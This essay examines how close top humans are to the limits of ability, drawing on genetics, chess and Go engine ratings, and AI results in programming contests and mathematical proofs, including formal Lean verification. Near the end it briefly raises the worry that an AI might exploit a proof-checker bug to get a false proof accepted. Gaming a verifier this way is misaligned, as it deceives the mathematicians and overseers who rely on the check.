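Mutation load could explain Houle's result. Laying eggs depends on nearly every organ, so mutations can impair it in more ways than they can alter the length of a wing. Reasoning probably depends on very many genes too, so it would vary for the same reason, however strongly selection favoured it. People would then differ mainly in how much mutations have impaired their reasoning.

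Hsu thinks this picture is roughly right and estimates that about 10,000 fairly rare variants, mostly harmful, account for the normal variation in intelligence. The estimate is shaky because the statistical noise in Hsu's data was larger than the signal. But Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) later found that UK Biobank participants with rare variants that disable important genes had lower cognitive scores on average.

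Older fathers pass on more new mutations, so their children offer another test. *The effect of paternal age on offspring intelligence and personality* (2013) found no reliable effect of the father's age on children's IQs after allowing for the parents' IQs. This is only weak evidence against mutation load, because one generation adds few mutations to those a child already inherits.

### Could anyone be 141 standard deviations above average?

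Hsu believes that existing genetic variants could combine to make someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. Hsu starts from a simple model in which *N* places in the genome affect ability. Each place has a helpful and a harmful version, and the effects are all equal in size and add up.

1. Everyone has two copies of each place, or 2*N* copies in all. Each copy is the helpful version with probability *p*, independently of the others, and then adds an amount *a* to ability.
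2. The average person has 2*Np* helpful copies, worth 2*Npa*. As with the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, the SD is *a*√(2*Np*(1 − *p*)).
3. Someone with only helpful copies scores 2*Na*, which is 2*N*(1 − *p*)*a* above average.
4. Dividing this distance by the SD gives √(2*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

If both versions are equally common, *p* is 0.5 and the maximum is √(2*N*) SD above average. With 10,000 places, that is 141 SD. Hsu uses a rougher formula, √*N*, which gives 100. The probability of getting all 20,000 helpful copies by chance is about one in 10^6,000.

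The answer depends heavily on how common the harmful versions are:

| Share of copies that are helpful | Harmful copies in the average person | Distance from the average to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 141 SD |
| 90% | 2,000 | 47 SD |
| 99% | 200 | 14 SD |
| 99.9% | 20 | 4.5 SD |

In the last row, about one person in 500 million has no harmful copies at all. About 16 people alive today would then be at the genetic maximum, and the best mathematicians might be among them. In the first row, the most gifted person alive, at a little over 6 SD, is about 135 SD short of that maximum. So the same model can place the best people at the limit or very far from it. Neither row describes people accurately. Common variants account for about a fifth of the variation in test scores, so rare harmful variants cannot explain all of it, and many of the variants that matter are much rarer than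 50%.

Adding up the effects is also hardest to justify in the first row. Hsu expects effects to add because harmful variants are rare, so few people carry two that interact. That argument fails when both versions are common. Addition may still describe ordinary people well, since they differ only modestly, but it can become inaccurate far from the average. For example, if several variants each make neurons more reliable, additional ones will do little once neurons hardly ever fail.

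The formula gives an impossible result for height. Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) found about 12,000 variants associated with height, so the model fits height as well as it fits intelligence. One SD is about 7 centimetres, so a person 141 SD above average would be more than 11 metres tall. Weight grows with the cube of height, but the cross-section of bones grows only with the square, so this person could not stand up.

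A helpful variant may still be at 50% frequency because its effect is too small for selection to act on, or because its other effects are harmful, as with the variants associated with both higher intelligence and a higher risk of autism. A person with all 10,000 helpful variants would also have all of their drawbacks.

Breeders have nevertheless pushed traits far beyond their original range. Hsu's best example is an experiment on maize that has run for more than 100 generations. The lines bred for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, partly because of new mutations. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. But eggshells take calcium from the hen's skeleton, and many farm hens break bones.

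Breeding has worked less well for running speed in horses. Mark Denny (2008) found that winning speeds in the American Triple Crown races had levelled off by the 1970s. The ancestors of horses had been running from predators for millions of years, whereas no wild hen gained from laying an egg every day. This supports Erdil's view that there is more room for improvement in abilities that selection has neglected, and it is more direct evidence than variation between people. Breeding experiments can measure how far a trait will move, but nobody has done one on the ability to prove theorems, so we don't know whether that ability is more like laying eggs or running.

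Using human SDs to forecast what AI will do is a problem because no data exist on people even 10 SD above average. An SD describes how people differ from one another. A score in SDs has a fixed meaning as a rank in the population, but it loses that meaning far outside the human range, where there are no people to rank.

### Test scores rose without new genes

Average IQ scores rose by as much as 30 points, or 2 standard deviations, on some tests over about a century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. Someone with an average score on those tests at the end of that period would have been in the top 2% or 3% at the start.

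Schooling is an obvious possible cause of the rise in scores. Hsu notes that American adults in 1900 had averaged about seven years of school. Better nutrition may have helped too, since Europeans also grew taller by almost 2 SD. Flynn put more weight on habits of thought. He argued that people in 1900 reasoned mostly about concrete, everyday things, and that their descendants learned to apply logic to abstract and hypothetical questions. That would explain why scores rose a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others.

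A study of conscripts rules out genes as the main cause, at least in Norway. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise in scores and a later fall when they compared brothers born in different years. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families had more children cannot explain the difference.

High heritability is compatible with all this. Twin studies measure what causes differences among people who grew up at the same time, most of whom went to school for many years. If everyone's schooling improves equally, the average rises and heritability stays the same. Genes could therefore explain most of the difference between two mathematicians today, even if better teaching would improve both by more than that difference.

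This makes the equal training that Erdil's argument requires a hard condition to meet. Of two programmers with ten years' experience, one may have had better teachers, harder problems or an earlier start. Jørgensen found that differences between developers did not grow with experience, which counts against the idea that good programmers pull ahead by learning faster on the job. The differences seem to exist early in their careers, but they could be inborn or come from childhood and education.

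### How far from the limit are the best people?

A developer 3 SD above average works about four times as fast as a typical one and has the same kind of brain. Most people are therefore well below what a human brain can do at programming, whether because of their genes, their training or both. The same must be true of proof, since most people cannot do what professional mathematicians do every day.

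It is much harder to infer anything about the best people. If they were up against a firm ceiling, we would expect many of them to have nearly the same results, just below it. Instead, all four of Jørgensen's data sets have a long tail of unusually productive developers. The careers of the precocious children also show no sign of a plateau within the top 1%. But samples of a few hundred developers and the top 1% of one country's children would not reveal a ceiling that only a handful of people in the world can reach.

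A big lead over everyone else is also a poor guide to how much room is left. The 2006 record for mental multiplication was far beyond what nearly anyone else could do, yet it has since improved fivefold. In the last row of the table, the leading people are also far ahead of the average, but no combination of the variants in the model could produce anyone better.

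## How far above the best humans are chess and Go programs?

To measure how far the best humans fall short of optimal performance, we need a task whose best possible result is known, at least in principle, as it is in chess and Go. Both games use formal symbols under exact rules, and both are new in evolutionary terms, since chess is about 1,500 years old and Go at least 2,500. From any chess position, perfect play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so every move either keeps the best available result or leads to a worse one.

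### A gap of about 800 points

Chess players compare their strength with a rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, 400 gives 0.91 and 800 gives 0.99.

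The highest human chess rating in December 2026 is Magnus Carlsen's 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). That is his lowest since November 2010, and two other players are 12 points behind. His peak of 2882 is the highest anyone has reached. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) put the program Lc0 at 3610 after 297 games, about 800 points above Carlsen's current rating. More recently, CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games.

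The last column of the table shows how often Carlsen would draw if the ratings were comparable and he never won.

| List | Program | Rating | Lead over Carlsen | Carlsen's draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, 2023 | Lc0 0.29 | 3610 | 806 | 1 game in 52 |
| CCRL, fast games | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 988 | 1 game in 148 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 | 1,025 | 1 game in 183 |
| CCRL, Fischer random | Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 1,289 | 1 game in 835 |

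Carlsen's rating and the programs' ratings are not really comparable, because his comes from games between people and theirs come from games between programs. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between them. The same version of Stockfish has ratings 264 points apart on two lists from the same group. Few results link the human and program pools, and no reigning world champion has played a serious match against a program on equal terms since Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006.

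In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be about level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, for example 7.2 seconds against two hours for 40 moves. Nobody has played that match. Programs have improved since, and Stockfish 19 alone gained up to 44 points on version 18.

### Where is the ceiling?

For positions with few pieces, computers have already found perfect play. A program first lists every checkmate, then every position from which one side can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on backwards until it has dealt with every position. *Performance and Prediction*, a 2009 paper on modelling fallible players, describes the resulting endgame tables, which give the correct result of each position and the number of moves to reach it. <br>

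Endgame tables covered positions with up to six pieces when *Performance and Prediction* (2009) came out, and they now cover seven. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. Chess starts with 32 pieces and has something like 10⁴⁴ possible positions, far too many to list.

Strong players do much worse than the tables even in endings that look simple. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queen against a computer that defended with a king and rook, using its table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

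There is an indirect argument that ratings for the whole game must have a maximum. A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a player who makes no mistakes in half of their games. Against a perfect opponent, that player would score 50% in those games, and so 25% overall even if they lost all the others. By Elo's formula, a player who scores 25% is rated about 191 points below the opponent. So once a program plays half its games perfectly, no player can be more than about 200 points better.

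The computer scientist Kenneth Regan thinks today's best chess programs could plausibly score 25% against any opponent if they varied their moves a little to prevent preparation. In seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he concludes that perfect play would have a rating between 3500 and 4000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Friedel also puts the limit at about 4000, arguing that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always reach one. Nearly all experts believe that chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it.

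But a perfect player might not get the highest rating. Perfect play guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, and in a drawn position many moves keep the draw. A player who picked among them at random would never lose, but would miss chances to give weaker opponents difficult positions, and so would draw games that Stockfish would win.

### Closer to perfection or to a club player?

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, rated people by the quality of their moves instead of by their results. They had a program, Rybka 3, evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, in hundredths of a pawn. A player's error on a move is the value of the best move minus the value of the one played. Regan and Haworth gave errors less weight when one side was already well ahead, because people at every level then care less about small differences. They also fitted a model of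 how each group of players chooses moves, which let them compare groups on the same positions.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, turned the results into a formula:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error in pawns

Someone who made no errors would therefore have a rating of 3571. The formula gives these errors for three human levels:

| Player | Rating | Average error per move |
|---|---|---|
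| Carlsen in December 2026 | 2804 | 0.050 pawns |
| Master | 2200 | 0.089 pawns |
| Club player | 1600 | 0.128 pawns |

Whether Carlsen is closer to perfect play or to the club player depends on the measure. He is closer to perfection in pawns lost per move, at 0.050 from perfect play and 0.078 from the club player. In rating, he is about 1,200 points from both if perfect play has a rating of 4000. By ratio, he is closer to the club player, who loses 2.6 times as much per move as he does, because the ratio of his loss to a perfect player's loss of zero is infinite.

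Game results exaggerate small differences in move quality. Losing a twentieth of a pawn per move adds up to two pawns over 40 moves, which is normally enough to lose to an opponent who makes no such errors. Carlsen's moves are nearly as good as Stockfish's, but he would lose almost every game in a match. People who expect AI to beat humans easily and people who think humans are already close to the limit could therefore both cite chess. How much a small advantage matters in research depends largely on whether research rewards being slightly better, as a race to prove a theorem does, or rewards work roughly in proportion to its quality.

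The figure of 3571 is shaky, because Rybka's co-designer thought it played at only about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth used here, which made it about as strong as the people whose moves it was used to evaluate. Regan's later analysis uses stronger settings, equal to about 3100 to 3200, but he warns against trusting it above 3100. A straight line through data from late 2024 puts a player without errors at 3193, well below existing programs, while data from online blitz games put such a player above 4600. The comparisons between human levels are much more reliable than the estimates of the distance to perfection.

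### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, thinks that on a scale of intelligence from mice to Einstein, the average person is very close to Einstein, because their brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals. He thinks forecasters wrongly space a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein at roughly equal intervals. If he is right, an AI that took decades to reach the average person's level could pass Einstein almost at once.

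The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found this convincing at first, partly because of Go. In 1997 the best program needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players ever, 4–1. But in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he reported that the researcher Katja Grace had found the opposite pattern in several fields. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst players to beating the best, and Go programs had improved fairly steadily until AlphaGo.

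The rating gap between a club player and the world chess champion is larger than the gap between the champion and the best programs. Mac Hack, a program from 1967, reached a rating of around 1500, the level of a modest club player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs therefore took 30 years to gain about 1,300 points within the human range, and have gained another 800 to 1,000 in the 29 years since.

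Alexander considered several explanations. One, from Grace, was that mutation load makes people differ a great deal even though their brains have the same design. Another was that brains are built for other tasks and can play chess only indirectly. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked a powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. The child can build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it will be very slow however fast the computer is. Good chess players would be those who can use more of the brain directly. This explanation suits new symbolic tasks well, but Alexander pointed out that self-driving cars were then stuck between the worst and the best human drivers, even though driving uses very old abilities.

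Alexander thought the explanation that fitted best was that human variation really is enormous. On this view, if a mouse scored 10 and a chimpanzee 20, an average person might score 100 and Einstein 200. Alexander found this hard to believe, and chess is weak evidence for it because mice and chimpanzees cannot play, so they cannot be placed on the scale.

How long machines take to cross the human range also depends on whether we measure one program's training or the progress of the whole field. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, began with random moves and, after 36 hours of playing against itself, passed the version that had beaten Lee. Researchers had needed decades to find the method and to get fast enough computers. Yudkowsky's picture fits the training run, and Grace's data fit the history of the field. In programming contests, the field crossed the range in a few years.

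### What Go professionals had missed

The top human chess rating has hardly changed in half a century. Bobby Fischer was rated 2785 in 1972, and Carlsen is now rated 2804. Ratings can stay level while everyone improves, but Regan and Haworth checked the moves and found that a given rating meant about the same quality of play in the late 1970s as in 2006–2009. Players had improved a lot before then. By Regan's measure, Wilhelm Steinitz and Johannes Zukertort played the 1886 championship at 2338, about 400 points below the level of elite tournaments between 1996 and 2012. The levelling off could mean that top players have reached the limit of a human brain.

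Go shows why a plateau in human skill is poor evidence of a limit. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to simulate 10,000 continuations, and compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's choice. Human play improved little in the 66 years before 2016, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2017.

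Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just left the program's preferred line. The gain was nearly twice as large for the move that first made a game differ from all earlier ones, which suggests that players had become better at finding new ideas.

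The study has no comparison group, because every professional could learn from the programs at about the same time, and it used a program to judge the moves. But the timing of the improvement is hard to explain unless players learned from the programs. Human brains did not change in 2016, so part of the gap between professionals and machines was knowledge the professionals lacked. Generations of full-time players had failed to find that knowledge, yet professionals learned some of it within a few years of seeing it.

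Human Go players did not learn enough to catch up. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against HanDol, a Korean program. He lost the game played on equal terms and won one of the two in which he had a two-stone head start.

Chess players have had programs stronger than themselves to learn from for much longer than Go players have, but the benefit at the top is less obvious. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026), which rates players by engine analysis of their moves, gives the Uzbek grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov 2898, against an official rating of 2778, so the quality of play may be rising in ways that official ratings don't show. Some of what programs find is also no use to people, who can learn principles from a program but can't calculate as it does. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) measured how many reasonable alternatives there are at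 each step of a program's best line. Players below expert level struggled when there were many, especially in positions where neither side was more than a pawn ahead, which are about two-thirds of the total.

### Teams of people and programs

For some years after chess programs surpassed the best humans, people could still help them play better. In 1998 Kasparov organised a match in which both players could consult a computer, and drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and which program's analysis to rely on.

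That advantage has largely gone. Correspondence chess players may use programs and take days over a move, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws, and it is hard to see what the person adds. The draws are also some evidence that the best programs, given plenty of time, play close to perfectly.

### An amateur beats a Go program

Go programs are not close to perfect play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, though it did not play Go well. It let KataGo form a ring around some of its stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers trained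 it against the attack, but researchers then found new attacks that worked.

Elo's formula cannot describe this, because it assumes that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will beat the third even more often. A high rating shows how well a player does against its usual opponents. KataGo fails badly on Regan's stricter test of scoring 25% against every opponent, so a much better Go player must be possible. Professionals are therefore further from perfect play than their results against KataGo alone suggest.

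### Twenty-nine million practice games

AlphaGo Zero's strongest version played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000, so the program had about 400 careers' worth of practice. That required the instant feedback that Narayanan pointed to in chess, and also fixed rules, which let a computer simulate the game exactly. Clinical trials can't be simulated exactly, so no machine could get 400 careers' worth of practice at them in 40 days.

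Ratings in games, including Carlsen's, also don't measure how well people work out what to aim for. Chess players all start from the same position with the same aim, whereas mathematicians have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and programmers have to find out what their users need.

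## How far have machines passed people in programming and proof?

Contest programming is the part of programming most like chess. Everyone gets the same problems under exact rules, and a computer marks the answers. AtCoder, a Japanese company, invites about a dozen of the world's best contestants to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals, which have two divisions. In the algorithm division, a program has to solve a mathematical problem exactly and quickly, so each solution is either right or wrong. In the heuristic division, contestants compete for the highest score on a problem whose best answer is too hard for anyone to find, such as planning routes for a large fleet of vans.

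OpenAI entered a model in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it ran without help for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists. It led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end. OpenAI had no model good enough for the algorithm division that year.

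Within months, machines were winning other contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals for university teams. An agent from Sakana AI beat all 804 human entrants in an ordinary four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. Its algorithm scored better than the one the problem's setters had intended.

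Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 World Tour Finals picked a heuristic problem they thought would favour people. They let contestants use language models, but only to write the code for their own ideas, so nobody lost because they typed too slowly. OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this is hard to predict.

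The algorithm final, held the next day, gave contestants seven hours to solve five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists two problems worth 900 points each, one worth 1,500 and two worth 2,500 each. OpenAI's system solved all five. Every human finalist failed to solve the same two problems, so none solved more than three. If those two were the ones worth 2,500 points each, the best possible human score was 3,300 out of 8,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes a 600,000 yen prize for beating the machine and finishing first, which nobody won.

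Machines can surpass people by doing the same work faster or more cheaply, by solving problems that no person has solved, or by producing arguments that no person can follow. Only the last would show directly that the human brain sets the limit. People can make up for working more slowly by taking longer or adding colleagues, and a problem may be unsolved because too few people have tried it.

The AtCoder results mostly show a lead in speed. If people had needed five days instead of two for the heuristic problem, the system was about two and a half times as fast, a tiny lead compared with a chip's lead over people at multiplication. The two problems that no finalist solved were still within human ability, since AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* credits all five problems to one writer, maroonrk, who must have known how to solve them in order to set them. But a perfect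 score gives only a lower limit on the system's ability, because the system might also have solved much harder problems. The published rules set no limit on computing power.

### Proofs that software is safe

Testing covers only a tiny share of the inputs a program might receive, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible messages of just 100 bytes. Formal verification proves that the program behaves in a certain way on every input, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 9,000 lines of code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the proof in 2009 and estimated that it took about 20 person-years.

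In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with a partner, Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Claude first fixed bugs in some of the libraries. If each library took 20 person-years, all 123 would take 2,460.

That sum makes the machine's lead look larger than it is, because the proofs cover different properties. Klein's team proved that seL4 does exactly what its specification describes, which rules out wrong results as well as crashes. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, on any input up to a set size. Such a proof could also hold for a sorting function that returned every list unsorted. Klein's team also spent about nine of its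 20 person-years on general tools that later projects could reuse. Claude's lead in cost must still be large, but measuring it would require giving people and machines the same program and the same property to prove.

### From ten problems to 372

AI's record on research mathematics changed a great deal during 2026. In February, OpenAI tried one of its models on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed a sixth was correct, but stopped believing so after other mathematicians analyzed it.

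By the summer, an OpenAI model was solving problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, apparently for all ten together. The software developer Willison (2026) takes the estimate to mean up to $2,000 for each. Even $2,000 per problem would pay a mathematician for only a week or two. But Willison points out that OpenAI did not reveal how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve.

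Other results cost far more. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether some quantity in the equations for a moving fluid can become infinite in a finite time. Its system constructed a case in which this happens when a specially designed force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Klainerman writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that this reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing.

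On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, more than most mathematicians make progress on in a lifetime. It withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

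OpenAI's write-ups were much worse than its results. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), the mathematician Huiberts complains that OpenAI did not properly credit earlier ideas and split its results into far too many papers. Huiberts thinks that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. OpenAI left much of that work to other people, so the price of finding a solution doesn't cover all the work of adding it to mathematics.

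### An algorithm, an impossibility and the primes

Three results from October and November 2026 settled much more famous questions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to find whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi's hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

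An OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm that Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it takes at most

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for a large enough puzzle the algorithm beats 2^(*cn*) for any *c*. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for a puzzle with 65,536 variables and still a half for one with 10⁷⁷. The algorithm is therefore of no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it simply tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

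The second result, VP ≠ VNP, shows that a calculation called the permanent is necessarily hard. For a square table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The two look almost equally simple, but a computer can find the determinant of a 50-by-50 table with about 42,000 multiplications, while the best known general methods for the permanent need more than 10¹⁶. Researchers had suspected since the late 1970s that no method based on addition and multiplication, whether carried out by a brain or a machine, could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. On 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that they were right. In a post called *VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow described the result as "for now, the most important computational complexity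 result of the year".

The third result is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error at that size cannot exceed about 550, and a similar guarantee applies to all larger numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no better control over the count of primes is possible. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean.

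### Had people missed a short argument?

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is refuted, the length of the argument could show why people hadn't refuted it earlier. Human memory may have been the obstacle if the refutation needs an enormous argument, but if a short one exists, people could have understood it and had only failed to find it.

OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and by 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a shorter, simpler one. Both gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the reasoning easier, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. Less than a month later, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a physicist's blog post, outlined the proof for readers interested in puzzles. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) then reported an even simpler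 refutation.

Fortnow does not mention whether O'Donnell or Kintali had help from AI. If they did, their speed is weak evidence about how fast people can digest a machine's proof. Such help would matter less for the test, because specialists can follow the argument whoever wrote it, and nobody had found it in 27 years. Go professionals before 2016 had similarly missed better moves that they learned soon after seeing programs play them.

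So people seem to have been held back more by too little searching than by too little understanding, at least for this problem. Part of the reason may be that researchers relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, which gave them little reason to spend years trying to refute it. A machine that tries thousands of problems can include ones that specialists consider hopeless.

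A short argument can also be very hard to find. At about one bit per character of English, a proof of 3,000 characters is one of about 2^3,000 possible texts. Neither people nor machines could check them all, so both depend on a sense of which steps are promising. The AI systems may have had a better sense of this than people, or may have tried many more ideas. The result doesn't show which. It was probably not a fluke, though. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), came out a day after OpenAI's, and Anthropic says that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to the paper's page, the text is mainly AI-generated and people understand "some parts" of it.

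### A proof that nobody has read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for an argument that people cannot follow. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages would take about a hundred years at ten pages every working day.

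Checking it took a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after confirming four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already checked it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
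3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. An error in a checker could in principle let it accept a false proof, and AI models had recently become very good at finding such errors. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem, though he had never seen an AI do so unprompted. His own checker, which also accepted the proof, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

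Formal proofs used to take people far longer to write. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Kepler conjecture, which says how densely spheres can be packed, among the theorems with formal proofs. Hales already had an ordinary proof when he began the formal one in 2003, and his team finished in 2014. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and formalised it within months.

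Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he set the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. Claude then carried the argument into parts of number theory that he barely knew. So the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone, but near the end Claude was ahead of the expert who had guided it.

Nobody yet understands the whole proof, but people may still be able to. Alpöge expects others to shorten it a great deal, and Torres reports that Scott Aaronson thinks extracting its ideas will take years. Mathematicians already accept human proofs that hardly anyone has read in full. The classification of finite simple groups takes up more than 10,000 journal pages, and Klainerman and his colleagues needed well over 2,000 pages to prove that certain black holes are stable. A 250,000-page proof is far longer than either, but its length may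 be due more to how fast Claude can write than to how complicated the argument has to be.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results released on 20 November by how well people understood them. The first, which Alpöge wrote with two other mathematicians and a lot of help from AI, has a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down. The second proves that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down with no outside force. Its strategy is clear, but the paper needs rewriting. The result on the Riemann hypothesis came last. All three came out together and involved the same mathematician, so the differences may partly reflect how much time people had spent on the writing.

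The written version of an AI proof may also give a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes did not match the written one. The theorem can still be correct, because Lean accepts only valid proofs, but the written explanation may be wrong.

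Machines can also help people read proofs. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

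### Nine problems in ten

The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000 that OpenAI's model tried. The model may have made some progress on others, but OpenAI posted none of it. Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* that impressive results in AI mathematics are hard to interpret without a "denominator", the number of significant problems tried. It offers a fixed set of open problems so that people can count failures as well as successes.

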